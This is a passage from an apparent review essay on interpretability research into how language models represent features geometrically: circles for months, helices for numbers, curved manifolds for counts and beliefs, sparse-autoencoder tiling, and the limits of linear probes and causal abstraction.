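The dot product of winter and spring is 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.5, and for winter and summer it is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. Every other solution is a rotation or mirror image of this one. The first two coordinates place the seasons in order around a circle, although we specified only similarities between pairs. The construction gives no meaning to the points between winter and spring.

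*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* develops this argument for months. In text, how often two months appear together, relative to how common each is, depends mainly on the time between them. The paper proves that word vectors trained on such text form a closed loop, whose coordinates rise and fall as waves over the year. If the association between months fades exponentially with distance, and there are many evenly spaced values, the wave that repeats n times a year has an amplitude proportional to

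1/√(1 + π²σ²n²),

where a larger σ means that the association fades more slowly. The slowest wave is the largest, and it produces the circle. But by this formula the wave that repeats twice a year always has more than half its amplitude, so the loop also bends out of the plane in which it looks circular. The predictions matched both word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the activations of a large language model.

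The circle remained even when the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned two months, provided the vectors had a moderate number of dimensions. They attribute this to many other words being used more at some times of year than others, so that the months' associations with those words are enough to put the months in order.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* found the same pattern in a small network that compresses a list of which words appear in a passage. The network stored 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, and its directions for the months formed a circle, with "Christmas" near December. Each month was a one-dimensional feature, either present or absent, with its own direction. In networks with more dimensions, the months' directions became nearly orthogonal and the circle disappeared. This suggests that the circle saved space by letting related words help reconstruct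 one another.

Both papers concentrate on months, so they don't prove that the weekday circle has the same origin. Networks trained on clock arithmetic form circles without such correlations, so not all circles have this origin. Still, a circle alone is not evidence that a language model stores a continuous variable or uses the circle in a calculation.

### Adding August as the number eight

The interventions by Engels and colleagues show that later layers read the day from the circle, but not that the model finds the answer by moving around it, for example by turning two sevenths of a circle from Monday to reach Wednesday. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B adds numbers instead. To find the month six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February.

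The researchers located the addition at layer 18, at the last token of the question. Just before that layer's neurons act, they could change the starting month and the number of months separately, but just afterwards they could reliably change only the result. Yet when they used probes to look for a circle for the answer at that token, they found none until layers 22 to 25.

Copying activations between tasks gave more direct evidence. When Feucht and colleagues copied the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied the result of "six months after August" into an addition problem, it tended to answer 14 or 114. Across copies from month questions into addition problems, the model answered with the copied sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time. Sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers even though both correspond to March,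 so the model had not yet wrapped the sum around the year.

The model's mistakes fit this account. Its accuracy falls when the sum goes past the end of the cycle, but passing December would make no difference if the model rotated around a circle.

| Questions about | Sum within one cycle | Sum in the second cycle | Sum in the third cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 68.1% | 30.8% |
| Weekdays | 95.2% | 87.8% | 25.0% |
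| Hours | 100% | 81.1% | 17.8% |

The evidence is weakest for weekdays. In the copying experiments, the sums came out four too high, as if Monday were day 5. In a steering experiment, the results were most consistent when Saturday counted as 0. Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand how the model numbers the days, though they found that the neurons it uses for ordinary addition also matter for the weekday questions. They studied one model and only questions that count forwards, so Mistral might still use its circle differently.

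Even this method doesn't reduce the calculation to one-dimensional features. Llama represents the sum by its position in several cycles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The numbers 4 and 14 share a point in the cycle with period 10, so the model needs a longer cycle to tell them apart. Llama uses these cycles, which suit decimal numbers, instead of rotating around a circle of months.

### One ring or seven rays?

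Like the months, the weekdays still can't be a single one-dimensional feature, but they could be seven such features with related directions, which the 2022 formula allows. Whether they form seven isolated points or a continuous ring matters for reducibility, because only the isolated points would count as a mixture.

As with the months, separate features would be hard to read from a plane, where a linear function meant to pick out Monday would be off by at least 0.40 for some day. But the averages for the seven days can span six dimensions, and if they do, a linear function can pick out Monday's average exactly. Whether seven directions describe the weekdays better than one plane therefore depends partly on how much later layers use the differences outside the plane. The interventions by Engels and colleagues suggest that later layers hardly need those differences for calendar sums.

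The case for mathematical linearity has become stronger. A passage mostly shifted all seven days by the same vector, as expected if the network adds a context vector to a day vector. Removing that shift cut the scatter from 0.65 to 0.23, a fall of about 87% in squared distance. Clock time also adds a component almost orthogonal to the weekday plane. The scaling condition fits less exactly. Uncertainty shortens a day's vector without turning it much, so length could measure confidence. But an even split between two days shortens the vector by only about a quarter, rather than the half expected if length were proportional to probability.

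A ray describes each weekday better than a line does. The point opposite Monday on the circle falls between Thursday and Friday, so the negative side of Monday's line doesn't represent "the opposite of Monday". The rays also start at the centre of the circle, not at the zero vector, and the centre moves with the context. A better test of whether networks need continuous features would use a concept without gaps, such as colour. Gupta and colleagues leave this for future work.

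## Can directions account for curved manifolds?

A network can afford seven directions for the weekdays. Numbers, dates and positions in a text have hundreds of values, and giving each its own direction would take up a lot of room. Networks often place such values along a curve that bends through several dimensions, which is the simplest kind of feature manifold. Since every curve fits into some linear subspace, we can always write it as

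φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

where z is the value, the u's are fixed vectors and the f's are functions of z. In this sense directions can account for any curve. Researchers disagree about whether the directions they find are parts the network works with, or pieces of an object that makes more sense whole.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three language models add two numbers between 0 and 99. Early in one of them, GPT-J, the numbers lay roughly in order along the axis of greatest variation. The activations also contained patterns that repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, which makes sense for a system that has to track evenness and last digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore modelled the activation vector for a number a as

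h(a) = C B(a), where B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)].

The four periods T are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and C is a fitted matrix with one column for each of the nine terms. With a single period, the formula gives an ordinary helix, shaped like a coiled spring. If that period is 10, the number 3 has the coordinates (3, −0.31, 0.95) and 13 has (13, −0.31, 0.95), so they are at the same point on the circle but ten units apart along the helix's axis.

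To test whether the model uses this shape, they changed the first number in a problem and replaced the activation at that number's token with the helix's approximation of the original number's activation. They then measured how much the score of the original answer rose. They compared the helix with the complete original activation, its first nine principal components, and a nine-term polynomial. The table gives the rise at the best layer of GPT-J.

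| Task | Complete activation | Principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix did better than the principal components, even though those are chosen to capture the most variance. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain its success. On three of the other tasks the principal components did better, which suggests that the representation of numbers contains something the helix leaves out.

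Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add numbers by adding their angles on each circle, like turning the hand of a clock. On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. Their sum, 432 degrees, is one full turn plus 72 degrees, which is the position of 2, the last digit of 12. They found that they could replace the activation at the last token with a nine-term helix for the sum, and at some layers this worked better than using 27 principal components. This is stronger evidence about how the model represents the answer than about how it computes it. Nikankin and colleagues had earlier attributed arithmetic in language models to a collection of heuristics in individual neurons.

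The helix is compatible with fixed directions, because each column of C is a fixed direction and the matching term of B(a) is the value coded along it. (The sine with period 2 is zero for every whole number, so only eight of the nine terms contribute.) But few people would have named the cosine of 36a degrees as a concept, and it has the same value for 3 and 7.

### Counting the characters in a line

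Many documents break lines at a fixed width, and a model that predicts such text has to predict where the breaks fall. It must track how many characters the current line contains, compare that with the usual width, and check whether the next word fits. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, using prose they had rewrapped to widths from 15 to 150 characters.

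The average activations for the 150 character counts formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation, even though a linear probe's success at predicting the count (R² of 0.985) might suggest a single "count" direction. When the researchers removed these six dimensions, the model's predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break. They also took a prompt whose last line had 42 characters and, within the six dimensions alone, replaced the average for 42 with the average for other counts. This changed whether the model broke the line.

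The model also uses the shape of the curve. Some attention heads compare the current count with the line width by applying a linear map to each and taking the dot product. The maps rotate one curve relative to the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, which makes the dot product high when the line is nearly full. The same rotation works for every width. If the model stored each quantity along one direction, the dot product would multiply the two numbers. With a count of 42, a width of 100 would give a larger result than a width of 50, even though the line is nearly full only at width 50.

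One head isn't precise enough to estimate the number of characters left, since its output is about the same for 5 as for 17. Several heads with different offsets give an accurate estimate together. Near the end of the model, the number of characters left and the length of the next word lie in almost orthogonal subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91.

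### Why bend a single quantity?

Gurnee and colleagues attribute the bending to the need to tell neighbouring values apart. If 150 counts were evenly spaced along one ray, the last would be 150 times as far from zero as the first, and normalisation would remove the differences in length that separate them. On a curve that winds through several dimensions, the vectors for all the counts can have similar lengths and still be reasonably far from their neighbours.

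A theory by Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, shows how much bending this takes. They define a feature as a set of values with a distance between any two of them, such as the years of a century with the number of years between them. They assume that each value has its own vector of length 1, that these vectors change continuously with the value, and that the cosine similarity of nearby values depends only on their distance d. For small d, this gives

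cosine similarity ≈ 1 − cd²

for some constant c. The squared straight-line distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, which here is about 2cd². A small step d in the concept therefore moves the activation by √(2c) × d. Adding up the small steps, we find that length *along the curve* is proportional to distance in the concept, although the straight-line distance between far-apart values is not.

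Suppose each year is represented by a vector of length 1, and neighbouring years have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Neighbouring vectors are then 0.2 apart, so the curve from 1900 to 2000 has length 20. Two vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, so the curve has to bend. It also can't stay in a plane, because there it would have to follow a circle at most about 6.3 long, and the years would start to overlap.

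Modell and colleagues give another advantage of extra dimensions: later layers can compute more functions of the value in a single linear step. For example, with the points (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9), four times the first coordinate minus the second gives 3, 4 and 3, which is highest for the middle point. No linear function could do that if the three points lay in order on a straight line. If the curve has enough bends, a neuron could respond to the 1970s and not to the decades on either side.

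They tested the theory on GPT-2's activations for the years 1900 to 1999, after isolating the relevant part with a sparse autoencoder. The order of the years along the curve matched their true order with a rank correlation above 0.99. But a rank correlation doesn't test the spacing, and the spacing the theory predicts depends on which distance the researcher chooses. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the representation of character counts becomes coarser as the count rises, so the difference between two counts is probably the wrong distance there. Some choice of distance would make the theory approximately true for almost any smooth curve, so a test is most informative when researchers choose the distance before they look at the activations.

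### Curves for beliefs

Some curves represent what a model expects rather than a value mentioned in the text. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions of the next number closely matched the distribution. The researchers call this an implicit belief about the distribution's mean and spread. When they varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activations formed a curve. Varying the standard deviation while keeping the mean at 500 produced another curve.

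They then tried to steer the model from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500. Adding half the mean difference between the activations for 300 and 700 moved the predictions to the right place but made them much too spread out. Following the curve kept the spread close to 100.

The mathematics of the final layer doesn't require this curve. Averaging the log-probabilities of two normal distributions with means of 300 and 700 and standard deviations of 100 gives, apart from a constant, the log-probabilities of a normal distribution with mean 500 and the same standard deviation. Under the formula that Park and colleagues use for the final layer, a straight path between two exact representations would therefore shift the mean without widening the distribution. The extra spread must come from something the ideal case leaves out, perhaps the normalisation before the output or poor estimates for very unlikely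 numbers.

The same experiments bear on whether features add. Sarfati and colleagues report that adding the two curves didn't reconstruct the activations for every combination of mean and spread. If the mean and the spread are separate features, this would violate Olah's addition condition, but they could also be a single feature with two coordinates. The experiments covered only numbers, so they don't show whether a model similarly represents its uncertainty about, say, the meaning of an ambiguous sentence.

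Local directions still worked well. Linear classifiers for nine values of the mean reached 99% accuracy at the last layer. Classifiers for neighbouring values had similar weights, and the weights for 350 could be estimated from those for 300 and 400. But a classifier trained to separate 300 from 350 worked only for nearby pairs of values, so no single direction covered the whole range.

### Covering a curve with rays

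A defender of directions can accept curved feature manifolds by treating each one as a continuous family of rays, one for each value on the curve, like Olah's cone of months. A sparse dictionary can approximate this family with a limited number of entries. Gurnee and colleagues found ten entries that cover the character counts. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters, another from about 45 to 65, and usually two are active at a time. The ten entries closely reconstructed the averages for all 150 counts, apart from slight kinks.

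The cone of months shows where such kinks come from. January is at (1, 0, 1) and April is at (0, 1, 1), so the point halfway between them on the circle is (0.71, 0.71, 1). If the dictionary has entries only for January and April, the closest combination is 0.57 of each, which gives (0.57, 0.57, 1.14), an error of 0.24. With an entry for every month, the error halfway between neighbouring months is only about 0.02. Overlapping entries can therefore approximate a curve closely, but the approximation is a series of flat pieces.

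Peng and colleagues go further and argue that curves may be a by-product of ordinary features. Suppose a dictionary has an entry for each month, the twelve entries have orthogonal directions, and each entry fades in and out over the year. The middle of January is at (1, 0, 0, …), and the end of January, which activates both January and February, is at (0.5, 0.5, 0, …). Over a year the dates trace a closed loop, and projecting them onto the two directions in which they vary most gives a circle. The loop comes entirely from which entries are active together. In the dictionaries they trained on embedding models, small sets of entries, such as a dozen for the months, were enough to recover the shapes formed by dates and by colours. The colour entries also worked across colour codes, ordinary text and images.

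This makes a curve weak evidence against directions. But it isn't evidence against a continuous variable, because we could work out where a date falls between January and February from the ratio of their overlapping activations, which gives the same information as its position along the curve.

A more serious worry is that the choice of entries could be arbitrary, as it was on the artificial circle of Engels and colleagues. A larger dictionary might then divide the curve more finely without finding anything new. Gurnee and colleagues checked this for the character counts and found that dictionaries of different sizes learned entries with very similar ranges. They suspect that the start of the line, which has no equivalent on a circle, anchors the entries. Some splitting did occur, as three entries covered the same range of about 20 to 45 characters, but one responded more strongly to long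 lines and another to positions near the line's limit.

### Does a dictionary break the curve apart?

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, argue that covering a curve with local entries obscures it. They say a dictionary *captures* a manifold if a small, fixed group of entries reconstructs every point on it, and the group has no more entries than the number of dimensions the manifold needs. A dictionary *tiles* the manifold if different entries represent different regions. They call tiling *shattering* when the regions hardly overlap, and *dilution* when many redundant entries overlap.

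Researchers trained five types of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and analysed only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each concept, such as years, weekdays, colours or temperature, they added dictionary entries one at a time and measured how much of the manifold the entries could reconstruct together. The reconstruction kept improving well after there were more entries than the manifold had dimensions, so the dictionaries had spread the manifold across more entries than its dimensions required. In tests with artificial manifolds, the autoencoders captured the manifolds best with about four active entries per input and did worse with fewer or more, so choosing the right sparsity may help.

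Tiling could explain several familiar problems with dictionaries. Different training runs would find different but equally good tilings. Increasing one entry would push the activation off the curve, and a description of one entry would miss the larger concept. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports, for example, that automatic descriptions of position entries often missed their role in counting. Each of these problems could also have other causes, including unsuitable sparsity settings and poor labels.

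Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that an autoencoder with accurate reconstructions must preserve the geometry. The order of the values therefore survives in the joint activity of the dictionary's entries, and it is too strong to say that the dictionary loses it. But the order can be hard to see. When the values were years, most of the dictionaries had some entries for the last digit, each active once every ten years, and others for the decade. If these were the only entries, 1969 and 1970 would share none, while 1960 and 1970 would share the entry for the last digit 0.

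The dictionary may, however, have separated two real components of a year that a plot of the whole curve blends together. We would expect a last-digit entry if the model places years on a circle with period 10, like the one in the number helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark also found in Llama-3.1-8B.

To reassemble the pieces, Bhalla and colleagues looked at which entries are active together. Entries that tile a curve may almost never be active together, since a text about a hot day rarely activates the entry for cold days. They therefore fitted an Ising model, from physics, which gives each pair of entries a positive or negative coupling after accounting for how often each is active and for its links to other entries. Strong couplings of either sign suggest that two entries belong to the same manifold. In a comparison on three known concepts, with three entries each, these couplings and a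 simpler measure of co-activation most clearly separated the entries by concept. Similarity between decoder directions, which Engels and colleagues had used to find the weekday circle in GPT-2, didn't separate them. Bhalla and colleagues regard their method as a workaround, because entries that respond to several things make the pattern less clear.

### Finding the curve without a dictionary

Another approach is to look for the curve directly. An ordinary probe for dates predicts the year itself. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) introduces a probe that also learns *which functions* of the year are easiest to read from the activations. It finds the best function, then the next best that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Regression then gives a vector for each function. These vectors and functions are the u's and f's in the formula for φ(z).

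Modell applied this to the songs, films, books and US places that Gurnee and Tegmark had used with Llama 2. For release dates, the most readable function was almost exactly the year, but several others were readable too. For places, one function was more readable than either latitude or longitude. When the release-date functions were rotated so that each was close to zero for most values, they roughly picked out individual decades, with an R² of 0.34 to 0.44 on new examples. Rotating the place functions in the same way picked out many individual states.

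The rotation doesn't change the curve. Smooth waves over the years and a set of decade detectors describe it equally well, so the curve can be well defined even when its axes aren't. But the result also fits the possibility that worried Gurnee and Tegmark, that the model has a separate yes-or-no feature for each region. Modell didn't compare the probe with dictionaries. He considers curved manifolds compatible with the linear representation hypothesis.

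To test for a causal effect, Modell added the vector for a target year to the activation at the end of a work's title and asked the model for the release date. The edits shifted the answers towards the target, most strongly at layers 8 and 14, and had no effect from about layer 20 onwards. Success varied widely with the target year. The model therefore uses the subspace, but the test doesn't show whether it treats the years as one curve or as a set of overlapping periods.

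### What would favour one description?

Real inputs that fill the gaps between known values would be evidence for a continuous variable. The weekday circle seems to have no such inputs. Colour is a better case, because Peng and colleagues recovered their shapes from standard six-digit codes, which specify about 16.7 million colours. Numbers and character counts take only whole values, but Claude's estimate of the character count is typically off by about five, so its activations don't have to fall at exact counts. Filled gaps would rule out a set of isolated points, but not a dictionary, because overlapping entries can represent intermediate values.

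Computation that acts on the whole curve is stronger evidence for treating the curve as one unit. The attention heads that compare the count with the width use one rotation to shift every count by a similar amount, which would be a strange coincidence if the counts were unrelated features. Local entries would be the better description if later layers read each region of a curve separately and treated the regions differently. Training larger dictionaries could help, because the dozen month entries would look like units of the model if they stayed the same, and like samples from a curve if they split into weeks and then days.

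For the character counts alone, a curve in six dimensions and a list of ten entries are about equally short descriptions. The geometric description is shorter when the counts are compared with the line width. If another ten entries cover the widths, describing how they interact with the count entries could take up to 100 separate weights, while the geometric description needs one rotation per head. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra burden a "complexity tax". A shorter description still has to predict what the model does, and the helix doesn't do this for some tasks.

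The short description can also be harder to find. Gurnee and colleagues began with probes and made little progress, because they didn't yet know that the model tracks the line width separately from the count. They learned which quantities to look for from the dictionary entries. For most concepts, nobody knows in advance what the curve's coordinate should be. Using their method, Bhalla and colleagues found one such case without looking for it, a group of entries that tracks how imprecise a measurement is in scientific text.

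## What if only a nonlinear readout can recover the information?

Every curve lies in some linear subspace, and linear functions can usually read at least part of what it stores. Exclusive-or, or XOR, is the standard example of a property that defeats them. Suppose a network stores two yes-or-no properties of a review on separate axes, with 1 for yes and −1 for no. The first is whether the reviewer uses words of praise, and the second is whether the reviewer is sincere. Sincere praise at (1, 1) is favourable, and so are ironic complaints at (−1, −1). Ironic praise at (1, −1) and sincere complaints at (−1, 1) are hostile. The review is therefore favourable when the product of the two coordinates is positive. (Strictly, XOR is true when the two properties differ, but swapping the labels makes no difference to how readable they are.)

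No linear threshold gets more than three of the four cases right. For example, the rule x₁ + x₂ > 1 accepts sincere praise and rejects both hostile reviews, but it also rejects ironic complaints. Linear probes for disc colour in the Othello network failed for the same reason. The product x₁x₂ gets all four right, and a layer with two ordinary neurons can compute it:

x₁x₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, −x₁ − x₂) − 1.

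This gives 2 + 0 − 1 = 1 at (1, 1) and 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 at (1, −1). If the layer writes the result to a third axis, sincere praise moves to (1, 1, 1) and ironic praise to (1, −1, −1), so sentiment now has a direction, (0, 0, 1).

### Did the feature exist before that step?

If information is all that counts, it did, because the first two coordinates already determine the sentiment, but so does the text of the review. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) notes, following earlier work, that a model's activation vectors contain as much information about a property as the original sentence does. By this standard, every feature a network computes is already in its input.

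*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) uses a stricter test. A state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the state could misrepresent the property. The last condition separates the two stages of the example. Once the third coordinate exists, changing it alone could give (1, 1, −1), and later layers that read it would treat sincere praise as hostile. Before that, any edit that changes the sentiment also changes whether the review contains praise or whether it is sincere. By this test, the feature starts to exist when the network computes the product.

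When only a nonlinear probe can recover a property, the network may not have computed it yet. It may instead have stored the property by adding a vector to the activation, but with too much interference for a linear function to read it. Or a later component may combine the coordinates itself and use the property, even though the property never has its own direction.

A property can also get a direction that nothing needs. With yes and no coded as 1 and 0,

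a XOR b = a + b − 2(a AND b),

so a network that stores a, b and their AND along separate directions also has a direction for their XOR. *Compressed Computation* (2025) uses a toy network of this kind to discuss an observation by Marks (2024), that linear probes often find XORs in models. Marks warned that this could ruin other probes. Suppose we train a sentiment probe only on book reviews. "Favourable" and "favourable XOR about a film" are then identical for every training text, but opposite for every film review. In the toy network, reading the XOR took a weight vector about 2.4 times as long as reading the plain feature. Most training methods for probes penalise large weights, so a probe would probably favour the plain feature.

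### Features that add but don't read linearly

A network can store features by addition even when a linear readout can't recover them, as in the earlier example of colours in a plane. If at most two of the three primaries are present, each point determines the amounts of all three, yet no linear threshold can detect red. Red is absent only in the third of the plane between green and blue, and a straight line can't separate that wedge from the rest. A nonlinear decoder can first find which two arrows a point lies between, then solve for their amounts. For example, (−0.3, 0.87) lies between red at (1, 0) and green at (−0.5, 0.87), and the solution is 0.2 of red and 1 of green.

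Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, the researchers who later proposed the atomic theory, separate two claims that others had often treated as one. *Linear representation* is the 2022 formula, here with writing vectors aᵢ and feature values zᵢ. *Linear accessibility* means that each feature also has a reading vector bᵢ for which

|bᵢ·x − zᵢ| < ε.

They asked how many dimensions d a layer needs for m features if at most k are active at once and all values lie between −1 and 1. The table gives the answers up to constant factors.

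| Decoder | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Any decoder | k log(m/k) are enough |
| Linear decoder | k² log m are enough |
| Linear decoder | (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary |

The first row is a classic result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. Its decoder returns the list of feature values with the smallest total absolute value among all lists that would produce x.

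Suppose a model has 100 million features, and the number active at once rises from 10 to 100. The number of dimensions given by the formula for an unrestricted decoder grows about ninefold. For a linear decoder, the necessary number of dimensions grows about 43-fold and the sufficient number 100-fold. The total number of features matters much less because it appears only inside a logarithm, so squaring it roughly doubles the result of each formula. Linear readability therefore allows a great deal of superposition but limits how many features can be active at once.

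The k² comes from interference. Each other active feature can shift a reading by as much as μ, the largest overlap between feature directions. If all these shifts have the same sign, they can total about kμ, so keeping the total below ε requires μ to be below ε/k. For random directions in d dimensions, the largest overlap shrinks only as 1/√d, so making it k times smaller takes k² times as many dimensions.

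Choosing better reading vectors can't avoid this. The table of all dot products bᵢ·aⱼ has at most d independent rows, and its diagonal entries must be close to 1 because each reading vector has to detect its own feature. By a theorem of Alon (2003), such a table must contain a sizeable off-diagonal entry if d is too small. Garg and colleagues applied this theorem to every large enough subset of features and showed that some feature must then receive leaks with magnitude above ε/k from at least 2k others. At least k of those leaks have the same sign, so an input that activates exactly k features whose leaks share that sign would push the reading off by more than ε.

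Only the overlap between one feature's reader and another's writer has to be small. Suppose the vectors cᵢ, p and q all have length 1 and are almost orthogonal. A network could write each feature with cᵢ + 3p and read it with cᵢ + 3q. The readings could still be accurate, even though any two writers would have a cosine of about 0.9 and each feature's reader and writer would have a cosine of about 0.1. This requires long vectors. Garg and colleagues proved that if all the vectors have length close to 1 and the errors are small, each reader must nearly coincide with its writer.

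Garg and colleagues also proved that adding a constant and an increasing activation function, such as ReLU, to a linear readout doesn't help it detect features that are either on or off. If the linear scores for inputs with the feature on overlap with the scores for inputs with it off, no such function can separate them. A single neuron in the next layer therefore has the same limit as a linear probe. They leave open what a two-layer decoder could do.

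### The worst case and the typical case

The k² requirement covers every possible combination of active features, including the unlucky ones whose leaks all have the same sign. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, instead fixed one combination and drew the directions at random. The leaks then have mixed signs and partly cancel, so k of them typically add up to about √k times a single leak. Without noise,

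d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

is enough to keep all m readings within ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

The next table applies this formula to 100 million features, with ε = 0.5 (enough to tell on from off) and δ = 0.01. The middle column uses the explicit formula from the proof by Garg and colleagues, (4k²/ε²) ln m.

| Features active at once | Dimensions enough for every combination | Dimensions enough for one given combination, with 99% probability |
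|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29,500 | 1,900 |
| 100 | 2,950,000 | 19,000 |

These numbers are sufficient, and smaller ones might also work. Large language models have up to tens of thousands of dimensions, so a hundred active features could be linearly readable in most combinations, with no guarantee for all of them. (The two limits that Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved for on-or-off features show the same contrast.)

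The 99% is an average over random directions. If a network's directions were random and unrelated to which features occur together, it would misread, on average, at most 1% of the combinations in its inputs. Trained networks don't meet that condition, since related features such as "Christmas" and "December" can have similar directions that make each easier to detect when both are present. Vompa points out that reading "Christmas in July" correctly requires detecting "Christmas" without help from "December". Vompa also calls the connection between these guarantees and real language models speculative.

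One way to look for features beyond the linear limit is to give a sparse autoencoder a better decoder. An ordinary sparse autoencoder reads each entry with one linear step and a cutoff. Vompa compared this with matching pursuit, which finds the strongest entry, subtracts it, and repeats this on what is left, much as one would decode an onion representation. When Vompa replaced activations in the language model Qwen3-4B with their reconstructions, the model's prediction loss rose by 0.100 with the ordinary autoencoder and by 0.041 with matching pursuit.

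That result doesn't show that the extra features couldn't be read linearly. Another iterative method, which corrects all the entries together, barely helped with four steps (0.098), and with sixteen steps it did worse (0.132) than the ordinary autoencoder. Vompa attributes this to a few extremely large activations in the language model, which matching pursuit removes before they distort the rest. In the vision model CLIP, where activations are more even, both iterative methods cut the added loss from 0.056 to between 0.020 and 0.029.

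### Any algorithm in any network

If nonlinear readouts are allowed, a strong enough probe can compute the property on its own, as the Othello probes illustrated. Control tasks help detect probes that memorise, but they don't help with a probe that correctly learns to multiply, because it isn't memorising.

Researchers hoped to settle such doubts with interventions. In *causal abstraction*, they write down an algorithm with named intermediate variables and test whether a network implements it. They learn an invertible map from an activation vector to a new list of numbers and reserve some of those numbers for one variable. They then replace the reserved numbers with those from another input, reverse the map, and let the network finish. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm would give. If the map is a rotation,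 each swap replaces the activation vector's component in a linear subspace with the other input's component.

The definition does not require a rotation, however. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with unrestricted maps, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are, and that different inputs produce different activation vectors at every layer. It also assumes that each possible output can be produced by some activation vector at every layer, and that the algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order.

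With these assumptions, the map can work like a lookup table. Each activation vector identifies its input, so the map can assign it the value the algorithm's variable would have for that input. After a swap, the reversed map can return an activation vector that produces the required answer, so the match gives no evidence about how the network works.

Sutter and colleagues tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. In their first task, a network is given two pairs of items and decides whether the items are equal in both pairs or in neither, so the last step has the same form as the sentiment example. In a small trained network, linear maps found the two equality variables in the early layers but did much less well in the third. Nonlinear maps found them nearly perfectly at every layer, so the results no longer indicated where the variables were. On a network with random weights,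 the most complex map still reached over 80% accuracy.

The second task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm's one variable recorded which of the two people does the giving. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was perfect for untrained Pythia language models of every size tested. The maps also aligned the algorithm, though less well, with two small trained models that had never learned the task. The theorem doesn't cover networks that can't solve the task, so in practice the problem extends beyond the cases covered by the proof.

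The most complex map scored almost perfectly throughout the training of the largest of these models, which has 410 million parameters, even though the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's progress much more closely and became nearly perfect only at the end. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to take this as support for linear representation, but found no formal justification for doing so. They call the problem a dilemma because linear maps may miss nonlinear information, while unrestricted maps can find anything.

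The dilemma is less severe if the map has to work on new material. The nonlinear maps failed when the test sentences used names that were absent from the training sentences. A map that finds a variable the network really uses should work for new names too. But this remedy is only partial, since the maps did generalise to new sentences with familiar names, and a researcher can't always tell which kind of new material will show that a map hasn't found such a variable.

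*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps also link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The risk was higher for a rotation combined with another linear map than for a rotation alone, although rotations alone failed on tasks that needed more flexible maps. Finding a false pathway doesn't rule out the real feature, which the model might store nonlinearly.

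### What a linear limit can hide

The main objection to linear readouts is that a network's own later layers aren't linear. An attention head, for example, scores a pair of tokens by multiplying each activation vector by a learned matrix and taking the dot product of the results. If one token stores x₁ along some axis and another stores x₂, each either +1 or −1, the head can compute x₁x₂ in one step. A linear probe given both vectors would get the product right in at most three of the four cases. A researcher relying on the probe might conclude that the information wasn't available, although the next component could use it immediately.

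*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reports that, as of August 2025, no pretrained language model was known to store a variable nonlinearly and use it. The onion representations came from small networks trained on a single task, and the weekday circle fits into a linear subspace. The paper also lists studies of arithmetic, sentiment, truthfulness and several other subjects that found variables using linear methods. But all of these studies assumed that variables would be stored linearly, so they would probably have missed a nonlinear one.

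### Matching the readout to the reader

Pimentel and colleagues take a middle position, proposing that a probe should have the same form as the component that reads the activations. For a model's last layer, which is linear apart from the final conversion to probabilities, the right probe is linear. For an attention head, the right probe is an attention head with newly trained weights. The limit on the probe then comes from the network's design rather than the researcher's preference.

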